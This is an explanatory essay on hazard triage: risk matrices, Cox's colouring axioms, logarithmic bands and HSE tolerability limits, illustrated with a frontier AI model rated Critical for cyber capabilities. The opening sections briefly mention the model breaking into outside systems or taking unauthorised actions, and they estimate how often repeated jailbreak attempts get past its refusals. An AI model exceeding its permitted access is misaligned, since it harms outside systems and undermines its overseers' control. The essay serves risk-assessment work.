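# Qualitative risk matrices, risk graphs and priority scores for sorting new AI hazards

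## What hazard triage is, and why new AI capabilities are hard to quantify

Hazard triage is a quick first sorting of things that could cause harm into those that need immediate action, those that need further study and those that can wait. Engineers in defence, shipping and the chemical industry do it with expert judgement and a few simple charts, because they rarely have the time or data to fully quantify every danger. Developers of advanced AI and their regulators face the same problem whenever a new model turns out to have an ability that earlier models lacked.

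There can be little time to assess a new capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, describes a few days of internal tests in which an unreleased model, Astra, showed large advances in programming and cybersecurity. The night before publication, the company concluded from these results and expert assessments that it could not rule out the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High".

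Criminals could use such a model to attack a hospital or a power company, a thief could copy it, or the model could break into outside systems during its own testing. OpenAI had to decide which of these hazards to examine first. It restricted network access and isolated the test environments, strengthened protection of the model's files, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls, and monitored every use in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating only on 1 September, after further tests, and named two pathways to severe harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions of its own. Neither announcement contains an estimate of how many attacks would follow or how much damage they would do.

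### Hazards, scenarios and risks

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) vocabulary defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" (*hazard*, 2013), and the UK product-safety regulator OPSS uses the same definition. The IEC defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (*risk*, 2013). *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) provides the standard illustration. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it in a rowboat is very risky, but a liner acts as a safeguard that makes the risk small. More safeguards reduce the risk further, though never to zero.

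By this definition, a new AI capability is a hazard but not yet a risk. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) stress that harm depends on the capability together with the people who use it and the weaknesses of the systems they target. Astra's skill at breaking into software is the same whether ten vetted testers or ten million strangers have access to it, but the risk is far greater with the strangers.

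Between the hazard and the harm lies a scenario, a particular chain of events that leads from one to the other. Kaplan and Garrick built their definition of risk on scenarios. An analyst answers three questions (what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences) and writes each answer as a triplet of scenario *s*, likelihood *p* and damage *x*. The risk is the whole list:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

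Severity is the damage *x*, in deaths, money or some other unit. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish two meanings of likelihood. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, such as the number of pipe breaks per thousand plant-years. A probability, in their sense, is a degree of belief, so it can also apply to an event that has never happened. For a new AI capability, probability is usually the only kind of likelihood available.

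They also objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence". A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths and a certainty of ten deaths both give ten expected deaths, yet few people would treat them alike. A triage tool that reduces each hazard to one label discards this difference, which may be acceptable if it makes triage faster.

A hazard's risk rating also depends on how the analyst divides up the scenarios. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guide for its safety engineers, warns about "accident splitting", in which an analyst divides one accident into two and makes each half look less risky than the whole. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that an analyst could keep dividing scenarios almost indefinitely.

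### One hazard in words, in bands and in numbers

Suppose criminals use a model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and shut down several hospitals. An assessor could state the likelihood and severity of this scenario in three ways. The figures are invented.

| Type of estimate | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative | Remote | Severe |
| Semi-quantitative | Band 3: between once in 100 years and once in 10 years | Band 4: between 10 and 100 deaths |
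| Quantitative | 0.03 events a year, with a 90% interval from 0.004 to 0.2 | Median of 25 deaths, with a 5% chance of more than 200 |

Paté-Cornell (2025) describes qualitative results as adjectives, such as calling a risk "small" or bigger than another. They are quick to produce, but one assessor's "remote" may mean once in a decade and another's once in a millennium, and a reader can't tell this from the form. Semi-quantitative methods define each category by a numerical range, and the assessor chooses the range. In quantitative methods, the assessor gives a number and states how uncertain it is.

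Official bodies define "semi-quantitative" and "quantitative" differently. *Measurements for Information Security* (2020), from the US standards institute NIST, separates the two by whether numbers keep their meaning outside the assessment, and counts bins and representative scores as semi-quantitative. The UK Ministry of Defence calls bands with numerical limits fully quantitative. For triage, it matters whether each category stands for a stated range, whatever the method is called. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accepts qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative methods, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

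The words in the first row of the table form an ordinal scale, meaning the levels have an order but no defined distance between them. Numbering the levels from 1 to 4 does not change this. Suppose two assessors both rate hazard A at 2, but one rates hazard B at 1 and the other rates it at 4. A averages 2 and B averages 2.5, so B ranks as worse. Numbering the levels 1, 8, 9 and 10 instead would preserve their order, but A would then average 8 and B 5.5, so A would rank as worse even though neither assessor had changed their opinion.

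Bands with stated limits avoid this problem, at least in part. They usually follow a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, commonly ten (one order of magnitude). Such a scale suits rare events, where plausible values may range from once a year to once in a million years and an assessor can hope to estimate little more than the order of magnitude. The difference between two band numbers then reflects how far apart the quantities are, and adding the likelihood and severity band numbers is equivalent to multiplying likelihood by severity. Ship-safety guidelines from the International Maritime Organization rank hazards this way.

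The bands are still so coarse that the expected deaths in the hospital example could vary by a factor of 100. The mildest case that fits both bands is 0.01 events a year with 10 deaths each, or 0.1 deaths a year, and the worst is 0.1 events a year with 100 deaths each, or 10 deaths a year. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the same factor for any cell whose two bands each span one order of magnitude, and concludes that engineers should not use a matrix to check whether a system meets a numerical risk target.

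### Two meanings of calibration

People who work on risk use the word "calibration" for two different things, and confusing them leads to false comfort.

Calibrating a tool means setting its categories and outputs so that people who follow it keep the risk within a stated numerical limit. This tolerability limit is the highest frequency of a given harm that an organisation or regulator will accept. According to the automation company Omron, designers calibrate a risk graph, a short decision tree used in process plants, by describing every input in numerical terms and basing the graph on explicit targets for how much risk may remain. The international guidance for such plants uses the term "calibrated risk graph" (IEC, 2016).

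A person who makes forecasts is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should happen. Checking this requires a series of forecasts with known outcomes.

A calibrated tool can still give the wrong answer if the estimates entered into it are wrong. Suppose a company will accept a certain disaster at most once in 10,000 years. For any hazard that assessors expect once in 100 years, its tool correctly prescribes safeguards that cut the frequency by a factor of 100. If the disaster would actually happen once a year without safeguards, the company will suffer it once in 100 years, a hundred times more often than its limit allows, because the assessors' estimate was wrong. Conversely, an excellent forecast doesn't help if someone chose the chart's "high" and "low" regions by feel.

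A high rate of agreement between assessors is not evidence that their ratings are accurate unless something else ties the ratings to the facts. An organisation can check agreement in an afternoon by comparing the bands that experts chose independently, but whether a band is right depends on what happens in the world, perhaps decades later. Experts who have all read the same test report may share its errors. They may also share an incentive. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a team that knows the matrix in advance may drift towards estimates that attract less scrutiny from managers. A team with that bias could agree perfectly and be wrong every time. Disagreement is also a problem, because a hazard has not really been triaged if its rating depends on who happened to be in the room.

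### What a full calculation needs

The model for a full risk calculation comes from nuclear engineering. Jackson and colleagues recount that the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a reactor accident down into component failures and operator actions, assigned a probability to each, and combined them. A fault tree works backwards from the accident to the failures that could jointly cause it. An event tree works forwards from a first failure and branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. In the simplest case, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, the accident happens once in 100,000 years.

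Even this simple calculation requires the frequency of the initial event, a causal model of which failures lead to the accident, and data on how often the safeguard fails. For a new AI capability, all three are at least partly missing.

The most obvious missing number is frequency. Medicines regulators can count cases of liver damage because doctors identify them by laboratory tests and record them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts such fields with frontier AI, where nobody has yet imagined some of the possible harms. If no earlier model had an ability, there is no record of accidents involving it. Records of older AI incidents are of limited help because, according to Jackson and colleagues, developers tend to report successes more than failures, and databases of software flaws typically omit any part that AI played. The baseline is also getting harder to measure. Once attackers use AI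 routinely, nobody can observe how often they would have succeeded without it, and researchers may have to recruit volunteers and measure the difference by experiment.

A causal model is harder to build for a general-purpose AI system than for a reactor because analysts cannot list in advance all the ways the system may fail or people may misuse it. Testing the AI system informs only one part of the causal model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI then built a version with newer flaws because it worried that the original had leaked into the training data. Even an uncontaminated result would show only that the ability exists, not how many people will try to use it, against whom, or how fast defenders will repair the flaws. The steps in the causal model may also depend on one another, since an AI system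 that writes better malicious code may well write better deceptive emails too. Jackson and colleagues point out that five uncertain quantities form ten pairs that might be correlated and ten quantities form forty-five, and that most current risk models assume independence.

Developers publish figures on their safeguards, but these do not measure how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed. OpenAI tested Astra on its own set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, and Astra refused 91.5% of the requests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a nearly 60% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and there are further layers of monitoring beyond the refusals, so the true probability could be much lower, or it could be higher for a skilled attacker.

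Expert judgement is the usual substitute for missing data, but Jackson and colleagues report that experts struggle to give informed estimates without earlier data to calibrate on. The shortage is more severe for some hazards than others. Analysts of cyberattacks can start from a history of attacks and losses and ask how much AI adds to it, but Ziosi and colleagues note that no relevant historical data exist for a loss of human control over an AI system.

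Numbers may still be useful. Kaplan and Garrick argued that insufficient data is a reason to use probability, because probability is the language for stating what one believes in that situation. They also proposed adding an "other" category to the list of scenarios, with its own probability, to cover what the analysts had failed to think of. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that numerical estimates make it easier to locate the source of a disagreement and to learn from mistakes. These are good reasons to state beliefs clearly, but they give little assurance that the beliefs are sound. Garrick later named incompleteness as the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis, even for nuclear plants, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

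A developer with only a few days to act cannot wait for this debate to end, but can use three simpler tools. A risk matrix is a table that assigns a risk level to each pair of likelihood and severity categories. It is easy to read but can put hazards in the wrong order. A risk graph is a decision tree that uses a few questions about a hazard to determine how much protection the hazard requires. A priority score is a single number that combines several ratings, usually by multiplying them.

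Assessors can use risk matrices, risk graphs and priority scores with words alone, or they can derive the categories from a numerical limit on risk. Whether a numerical limit improves the sorting of hazards is an open question. It may give "remote" the same meaning for everyone and expose an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand, or it may only add respectable-looking numbers to guesses the experts would have made anyway.

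## How a risk matrix combines likelihood and severity, and where it misranks hazards

Each row of a risk matrix is a band of likelihood, and each column is a band of severity. The matrix's designers give each cell a risk level, and usually a colour, before anyone rates a hazard.

### From two ratings to a colour

The designers of a risk matrix first decide how many bands each axis needs and describe each band in words or as a numerical range. Five bands on each axis is the most common choice in the oil industry, although *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), an article in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, also mentions companies that use three or eight. Assessors then take one scenario at a time and pick a band for its likelihood and another for its severity. The cell where the two bands meet gives the risk level.

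The last step is to act on the colour. Green usually means that the risk is acceptable, yellow that staff should monitor it and reduce it if they can, and red that they must reduce it. Some organisations stop work when a hazard is red. The UK Ministry of Defence also uses the risk level to decide how senior a manager must be to accept the risk, so that senior staff see the main dangers without being overwhelmed by minor ones.

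The matrix below comes from MIL-STD-882C, a version of the US military's system safety standard, as reproduced in Krisper (2021), *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. Its columns are reversed here so that severity increases from left to right.

| Likelihood | Negligible | Marginal | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Medium | High | High | High |
| Probable | Low | Medium | High | High |
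| Occasional | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Remote | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Improbable | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The table doesn't help assessors choose between its words, so they can rate the same hazard differently. In the scenario where criminals use an AI model to shut down several hospitals, an assessor who calls the likelihood "remote" and the severity "catastrophic" gets a rating of High. One who calls the likelihood "improbable" and the severity "catastrophic" gets Medium, and one who chooses "improbable" and "critical" gets Low.

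The first edition of the US Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882, published in July 1969, defined levels of hazard but had no matrix, according to McAllister and Turner's *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*. *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) added a category for a hazard's probability beside the one for its severity, but did not combine the two in a table. Version C, published in 1993, helped spread the matrix beyond the armed forces into highway construction, terrorism analysis and corporate risk management. The foreword to *MIL-STD-882E* lists higher dollar values in the descriptions of severity, so an accident of the same cost could fall into a milder category than in an earlier edition.

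### Cox's rules for colouring the cells

Designers mostly colour risk matrices by intuition. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that very few colourings can agree with calculated values of risk. Eight to Late's blog post for project managers, *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, explains the argument.

Cox takes risk to be likelihood multiplied by severity. In the basic case, both run from 0 to 1 and are divided into bands of equal width. Hazards with the same risk lie on a curve. For a risk of 0.2, the curve passes through a likelihood of 0.2 with a severity of 1, a likelihood of 0.4 with a severity of 0.5, and a likelihood of 1 with a severity of 0.2. Because the cell borders are straight horizontal and vertical lines, these curves cut across cells wherever the borders are placed.

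Cox therefore asks for less than perfect agreement. His first axiom, weak consistency, requires only that every hazard in a red cell poses a greater risk than every hazard in a green cell. Two lemmas follow from it.

The first lemma is that a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. Suppose that a green cell covers likelihoods from 0.2 to 0.4 and severities from 0.4 to 0.6, and that the cell to its right, with severities from 0.6 to 0.8, is red. A hazard with likelihood 0.39 and severity 0.59 is then green with a risk of 0.23, while one with likelihood 0.21 and severity 0.61 is red with a risk of only 0.13. This happens at any shared edge because the curve of equal risk through its midpoint slopes downwards, leaving some higher risks on the green side and some lower risks on the red side.

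The same argument works for other pairs of neighbouring colours, such as yellow and green. Every matrix with at least two colours must therefore contain some rank reversals, pairs in which the smaller risk gets the higher rating. Weak consistency only rules out reversals between green and red.

The second lemma is that no red cell can lie in the bottom row or the leftmost column, where likelihood or severity is lowest, because the risk in those cells can be as low as zero. With five bands on each axis, the bottom row contains a hazard with likelihood 0.001 and severity 0.9, whose risk is 0.0009. The green corner cell contains a hazard with 0.19 on both axes, whose risk is 0.036, forty times as much. If the first hazard's cell were red, the matrix would rank the two in the wrong order. Together, the lemmas mean that a weakly consistent matrix needs at least three colours.

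Under the second axiom, betweenness, a hazard that gets slightly worse cannot move straight from green to red. Formally, any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red one must pass through a cell of another colour. Red and green cells therefore cannot touch at a corner, so no two-by-two matrix satisfies the axiom. The military matrix above also fails. It rates a "remote" and "marginal" hazard as Low, but a slight increase in both likelihood and severity can move the hazard diagonally to "occasional" and "critical", which is High.

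Ideally, hazards with equal risks would get equal colours. No whole matrix can achieve this because curves of equal risk cut across cells, so the third axiom, consistent colouring, requires it only at the extremes, red and green. A cell is red if its risks reach as high as those in other red cells and none is as low as a risk in any green cell. The rule for green is the mirror image, and the remaining cells get an intermediate colour.

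From these three axioms, Cox proves that the whole bottom row and the whole leftmost column must be green, and that the second row and second column can contain no red. A three-by-three matrix then has only one possible colouring with three colours: five green cells along the bottom and left, one red cell in the top right corner and three yellow ones. A four-by-four matrix also has just one, with seven green cells, four red cells in the top right and five yellow. A five-by-five matrix has two possible colourings, one of which is this:

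| Likelihood | Severity 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1 | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.6–0.8 | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| 0.4–0.6 | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0.2–0.4 | Green | Green | Green | Green | Green |
| 0–0.2 | Green | Green | Green | Green | Green |

The highest risk in any green cell is 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 and the lowest in any red cell is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the matrix is weakly consistent. The drawback is that 17 of its 25 cells are green.

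Such a matrix can rank few pairs of hazards with certainty. Cox estimates that a typical matrix correctly and unambiguously compares less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs. For the matrix above, Pickering and Cowley (2010), in *Risk Matrices*, multiply 3/25 by 17/25 and get 8.2%. But that counts only pairs in which the first hazard is red and the second green. Including the opposite order doubles the share to about 16%. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, another 52% of pairs get the same colour. In the remaining 32%, one hazard is yellow and the other is not, so the colours will usually rank them correctly, but not with certainty.

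The green bottom row is the most awkward of these results for anyone who worries about catastrophes, because a hazard in the lowest likelihood band is rated green however severe it is. Pickering and Cowley give a meteorite strike as an example in the rule's favour. Many matrices require some preventive action against a strike because it would be catastrophic for the person it hits, even though the likelihood is negligible. But the rule also depends on measuring severity in equal steps. If five equal bands cover 0 to 10,000 deaths, an accident that kills 1,900 people falls into the mildest band, together with one that kills nobody.

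### When the severe hazards are the rare ones

Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance if likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe hazards tend to be less likely. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his example, which uses a matrix with two bands on each axis. A hazard is rated Low if it is low on both axes, High if it is high on both, and Medium otherwise.

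Suppose that the bands meet at 0.5 and that every hazard's likelihood equals 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with likelihood 0.35 and severity 0.40 is rated Low and has a risk (likelihood times severity) of 0.14. One with likelihood 0.60 and severity 0.15 is rated Medium but has a risk of only 0.09. The matrix misorders every other pair of a Low and a Medium hazard too, because two numbers with a fixed sum have a larger product when they are closer together, and likelihood and severity are always closer together for the Low hazards. Ordering these pairs by coin toss would be more accurate, since it would get half of them right on average.

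The exact straight line makes this an extreme case, and a looser correlation would leave some pairs in the right order. Still, Vatanpour and colleagues expect more serious hazards to be less likely in many, if not most, of the situations where people use matrices, because organisations have already worked to make their most serious hazards rare. They found the predicted error in data on infections from blood transfusions, but its practical scope was limited. A list of hazards from a new AI model could well show a similar pattern, with frequent petty fraud and rare attacks on hospitals.

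### What logarithmic bands repair

Many of the problems described so far come from bands of equal width. In *Addressing Issues in the Design and Use of Risk Matrices*, a presentation to chemical engineers, Baybutt (2015) identifies linear axes as the flaw and recommends logarithmic ones. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, also finds that logarithmic axes separate hazards better when their risks differ by large factors.

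When each band in a logarithmic matrix spans a factor of ten, cells of equal risk lie along straight diagonals, so a designer can colour the matrix by diagonal and no longer has to make the whole bottom row green. An event that happens between once in 10,000 and once in 1,000 years and kills between 1,000 and 10,000 people causes between 0.1 and 10 expected deaths a year. One that happens between once in 100 and once in 10 years and kills between one and ten people causes between 0.01 and 1. The rarer event should be rated higher, which this colouring allows.

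Rank reversals still occur after the change. The three hazards below are invented, and the matrix has likelihood bands of 1–10% and 10–100% and a loss band of $10–100 million.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Likelihood band | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | $90 million | $8.1 million | 1–10% | Medium |
| B | 11% | $11 million | $1.21 million | 10–100% | High |
| C | 1.1% | $11 million | $0.121 million | 1–10% | Medium |

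All three losses fall into the same band, so likelihood alone decides the rating. B gets the higher rating because its likelihood of 11% is just above the boundary and A's 9% is just below it, although A's expected loss is nearly seven times as large. A manager who relied on the matrix and had money to deal with only one hazard would choose B and leave the larger risk alone.

Hazards A and C show range compression, where a matrix gives the same category to hazards whose risks differ greatly. Both are Medium, but A's expected loss is 67 times C's. Expected losses in their cell can range from $0.1 million (1% of $10 million) to $10 million (10% of $100 million).

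Logarithmic bands limit how wrong the order can be. B's cell runs from $1 million to $100 million and overlaps with the cell of A and C only between $1 million and $10 million. Reversals can occur only within that overlap, and they can never exceed a factor of ten. Cells two diagonals apart do not overlap, so a single diagonal of yellow between green and red is enough for weak consistency, whatever the correlation between likelihood and severity. Correlation can still cause misranking between neighbouring diagonals. The likelier hazard of A and B is the milder one, and the matrix would put a list made up of such pairs entirely in the wrong order.

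These guarantees hold only if every band has an upper and a lower limit, but real matrices often leave the outermost bands open. JPT describes a scale whose top category, "catastrophic", covers every loss above $20 million. A loss of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost after the Macondo oil-well blowout, gets the same score as one just over $20 million, though it is about 2,500 times as large.

The likelihood axis has the same weakness. Krisper repeats an example from Cox in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under the military standard, both leaks arguably count as "frequent", the top category, so severity alone determines their ratings, which are Medium for the small leak and High for the large one. Yet the machine with the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other.

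The remedy for open bands is to extend the scale. Primatech's *Designing Risk Matrices*, a guidance note from a process-safety consultancy, advises designers to cover every severity and likelihood an assessor could meet, and treats a scenario outside the range as a sign that the scheme is inadequate. Covering the full range is harder for AI hazards than for a chemical plant, where the number of people within reach of an explosion limits the possible deaths.

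Primatech also recommends that bands not overlap at their ends, since otherwise two assessors can put the same number in different bands. Bands should be as narrow as assessors can reliably tell apart, to reduce range compression. Combinations with the same underlying risk should get the same level, which colouring by diagonals achieves. Another Primatech note, *Use of Risk Matrices in Process Safety*, recommends carefully mapping the bands to risk levels to avoid rank reversals. By the argument behind Cox's first lemma, careful mapping can make reversals small and confine them to neighbouring levels, but it can't eliminate them as long as each band stands for a range.

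### Matrices in the oil industry

Cox's results would matter little if companies already designed their matrices well. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel checked whether the oil industry does, in a paper for the Society of Petroleum Engineers that the JPT article summarises. They searched the industry's database of technical papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They kept the 30 that dated from 2000 or later, both recommended and demonstrated a matrix, and did not repeat an example.

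The papers recommended risk matrices as best practice, but most coloured theirs inconsistently, with some red cells standing for less risk than some yellow ones. The three researchers also looked for published scientific studies showing that matrices improve decisions and found none.

They identified three further defects. The first is that the ranking can depend on whether high or low scores mean worse hazards. Of the 30 papers, 25 gave worse hazards higher scores and five gave them lower scores. If a company scores each axis from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and multiplies the two scores, a hazard with likelihood 5 and severity 1 gets 5. A hazard with 3 on both axes gets 9, so it ranks as worse. If the company reverses both scales so that 1 is the worst score, the products are still 5 and 9, but the lower product now means the worse hazard, so the first hazard ranks as worse. Adding the scores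 instead removes this defect, because reversing both scales does not change how the hazards rank by sum.

A ranking can also change when the designer moves the boundaries between bands. The researchers used a multiplier to vary the width of the bands, and the order of the risks changed in most of the scoring schemes they tried. In the example above, a boundary at 8% or 12% instead of 10% would have given A and B the same rating. Logarithmic bands don't help, because the designer still has to decide where the first boundary goes. A numerical limit on risk can at least give the designer a reason to put that boundary in a particular place.

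The third defect is distortion, which they measured with a "lie factor" that compares the differences in a chart with the differences in the underlying data. In the matrices they studied, the distortion varied across the table, unlike in a logarithmic chart, which shrinks large differences but treats all the data the same way. On the scale in the JPT article, for instance, one loss band runs from $5 million to $20 million and the next has no upper limit. Regular logarithmic bands remove most of this unevenness. None of the 30 papers contained enough quantitative information to calculate the lie factor for its own matrix.

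### What assessors lose when they choose a cell

Even a well-designed matrix gives a poor rating if assessors cannot identify the right cell. Krisper lists 24 problems with matrices and similar scoring methods, from the choice of factors to the final decision. Several concern arithmetic with ordinal numbers, but three others would affect anyone who rates a hazard on a matrix, even without arithmetic.

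The categories in a risk matrix can be ambiguous. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, includes a rating for how often drivers encounter a dangerous situation. The second level covers situations that occur a few times a year for the great majority of drivers, and the third covers those that occur once a month or more often for an average driver. A situation that occurs eight times a year could arguably belong to either, and neither "great majority" nor "average driver" has an exact meaning. The choice can matter a lot, since Krisper estimates that moving a borderline case from the strictest safety class to the next one halves the development effort. Numerical ranges with no gaps between them would remove most of this ambiguity, but not the temptation to pick the category that requires less work.

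A matrix cell also cannot show how uncertain an estimate is. The quantitative version of the hospital scenario in the previous section had a 90% interval from 0.004 to 0.2 events a year, which spans three logarithmic bands. An assessor who enters the best estimate of 0.03 records the middle band, and later readers cannot tell this hazard from one whose frequency is known almost exactly. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests drawing error bars on the matrix. This restores the lost information, but a bar that reaches from green to red leaves a manager without a clear instruction. That may be the right outcome for triage, since such a hazard is an obvious candidate for further study.

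A similar difficulty arises when one event can end in several ways. A cyberattack expected once in ten years might kill nobody in 90% of cases, ten people in 9% and 1,000 people in 1%. That averages 10.9 deaths per attack, or about 1.1 a year. An assessor who rates the typical outcome will record no deaths, while one who combines the worst outcome with the frequency of the attack will in effect record 100 deaths a year, about ninety times the actual average. Assessors can avoid both errors by giving each outcome its own likelihood, so that 1,000 deaths counts as a once-in-1,000-years event, but a matrix gives them no way to add the separate ratings into a total.

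Krisper's third point is that a slight change in an estimate near a boundary can move a hazard by a whole level, while a large change in the middle of a band has no effect. A and B in the table above are an example.

Krisper concludes that organisations should replace matrices with fully quantitative methods. Doing so would not remove all 24 problems. He concedes that analysts using numbers can also overlook an important factor and may also wait years to find out whether they were right. But his alternative does not necessarily require much data. Experts state a plausible range for each quantity, and a computer draws many random values from these ranges to produce a curve showing the probability of exceeding each level of loss. This is a serious challenge to matrices with numerical bands, because an expert who can place a hazard between once in 100 years and once in 10 years has already stated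 a range. Replacing that range with the label "band 3" saves little work and loses information.

### The defence that matrices are only for screening

Supporters of matrices mostly accept these criticisms and reply that nobody should use a matrix for exact ranking. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends matrices as a coarse sift early in a project, to identify the issues that need more detailed analysis. Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends matrices while listing their limitations, considers the discussion they prompt "sometimes more useful than the actual rating". When Bratvold presented the oil-industry findings, some practitioners objected that matrices were still good communication tools. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, he answered that companies using matrices are "having the wrong conversation".

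The screening defence is convincing for some defects. If a matrix has regular logarithmic bands, a reversal between neighbouring levels involves risks within a factor of ten of each other. Their order hardly matters if nobody can estimate the hazards more precisely than that. Range compression also does less harm if a closer assessment follows, because analysts can then separate A from C. Vatanpour and colleagues similarly recommend that matrices inform decisions without determining them.

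An assessor who wrongly rates a hazard red wastes some time before discovering the mistake, but a hazard wrongly rated green may never be looked at again. Open-ended bands and poorly chosen colours are therefore serious defects even in a matrix meant only for coarse screening. Screening also does not protect against accident splitting, in which one accident is divided into several hazards that each rate green but may together rate red.

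Colouring each cell by the highest risk it contains guards against wrongly green ratings. Pickering and Cowley note that this rounding up leaves fewer hazards in the low category. Rounding up also makes the row for the lowest likelihood hard to colour. Primatech wants the least likely and most severe combination to require no further action. Extra safeguards usually only make an accident less likely, so a team whose hazard is already in the lowest likelihood band would otherwise never be finished. A matrix can meet both demands only if that band is set low enough that even the worst outcome in it is tolerable.

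Suppose a company wants to examine any hazard with an expected loss above $1 million, and it rates each cell by the highest expected loss the cell can contain. The cell that holds A and C reaches $10 million, so it cannot be green. The company will spend time on C, whose expected loss of $0.121 million is below the threshold, but it will not overlook A.

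## Setting the boundaries of a matrix from a numerical limit on risk

A company that examines every hazard with an expected loss above $1 million still has to justify choosing that threshold over $100,000 or $10 million. Where accidents can kill people, many designers derive the boundaries of a matrix from a limit on the tolerable frequency of deaths.

### Where the limits come from

The best-known limits come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator. It divides risks into three regions. HSE rules out activities in the unacceptable region whatever their benefits, apart from exceptional cases. People accept risks in the tolerable region for the sake of the benefits, provided that whoever creates the risk reduces it as far as reasonably practicable, that is, until any further measure would cost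 grossly more than it is worth. Risks in the broadly acceptable region are similar to those that people consider trivial in daily life, and HSE usually asks for no further measures.

Individual risk is the chance that one particular person will die in a given year. HSE puts the upper boundary of the tolerable region at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, and the lower boundary at 1 in a million for both. *Risk Criteria* (Lewis, 2007) explains that HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it roughly matched the risk in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. This limit is lenient for most industries. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work.

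Individual risk does not measure how many people die together. If 10,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death a year, an average of one will die every ten years. The same average could come from single deaths spread over the decades or from one disaster every 10,000 years that kills a thousand people. Societal risk distinguishes these cases. Analysts plot it as a frequency-fatality (F-N) curve, which shows, for each number of deaths N, the frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people.

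HSE's limit on societal risk is a single point on this graph. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. Extending the point to other numbers of deaths requires a line:

F(N) = k / Nᵃ

On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −a. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, withdrawn advice for assessing major industrial sites, assumed a slope of −1. The constant k is then 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01. The limit is once in 1,000 years for accidents with at least 10 deaths and once in 100,000 years for those with at least 1,000. The guidance put the boundary of the broadly acceptable region a hundred times lower.

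A steeper slope sets a stricter limit on large disasters. Lewis imagines a company that could survive an accident with 10 or more deaths once in 10 years, but one with 100 or more only once in 300 years. The line through these two points has a slope of about −1.5 and allows an accident with 1,000 or more deaths only once in 9,000 years. With the same starting point and a slope of −1, the limit would be once in 1,000 years.

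Baybutt (2012) points out in *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* that a slope of −1 is already somewhat stricter on large accidents than on small ones, though engineers once thought it treated them alike. Because F is a cumulative frequency, the frequency of accidents with exactly N deaths falls roughly with the square of N on such a line. The extra strictness matters little in a matrix with tenfold severity bands, since the line still allows about the same number of expected deaths in each band.

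### Which part is a value judgement

How often people should tolerate an accident and what slope the line should have are value judgements, unlike how often the accident will happen, which is a question of fact even if nobody knows the answer.

HSE writes that its boundaries come from long negotiation and reflect the values of the people affected as well as what is practicable. The 50-death limit goes back to reports, discussed in Parliament, on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. After improvements to the site, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. Where no regulator has set a limit, the company must choose its own. DNV's *Risk criteria* (2017) describes such numbers as the organisation's own judgement, which technical advice can guide but not determine.

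Lewis compared the upper limits on societal risk that regulators in several countries use and found that they differ by a factor of more than 100. In a matrix with tenfold bands, two engineers who agreed on every estimate could therefore draw the boundary two rows apart because their countries use different limits.

HSE also treats its own figures as guidelines. In the late 1990s, the average risk of death from the use of gas in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, which is broadly acceptable. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords avoided cheap safety checks and exposed their tenants to an above-average risk.

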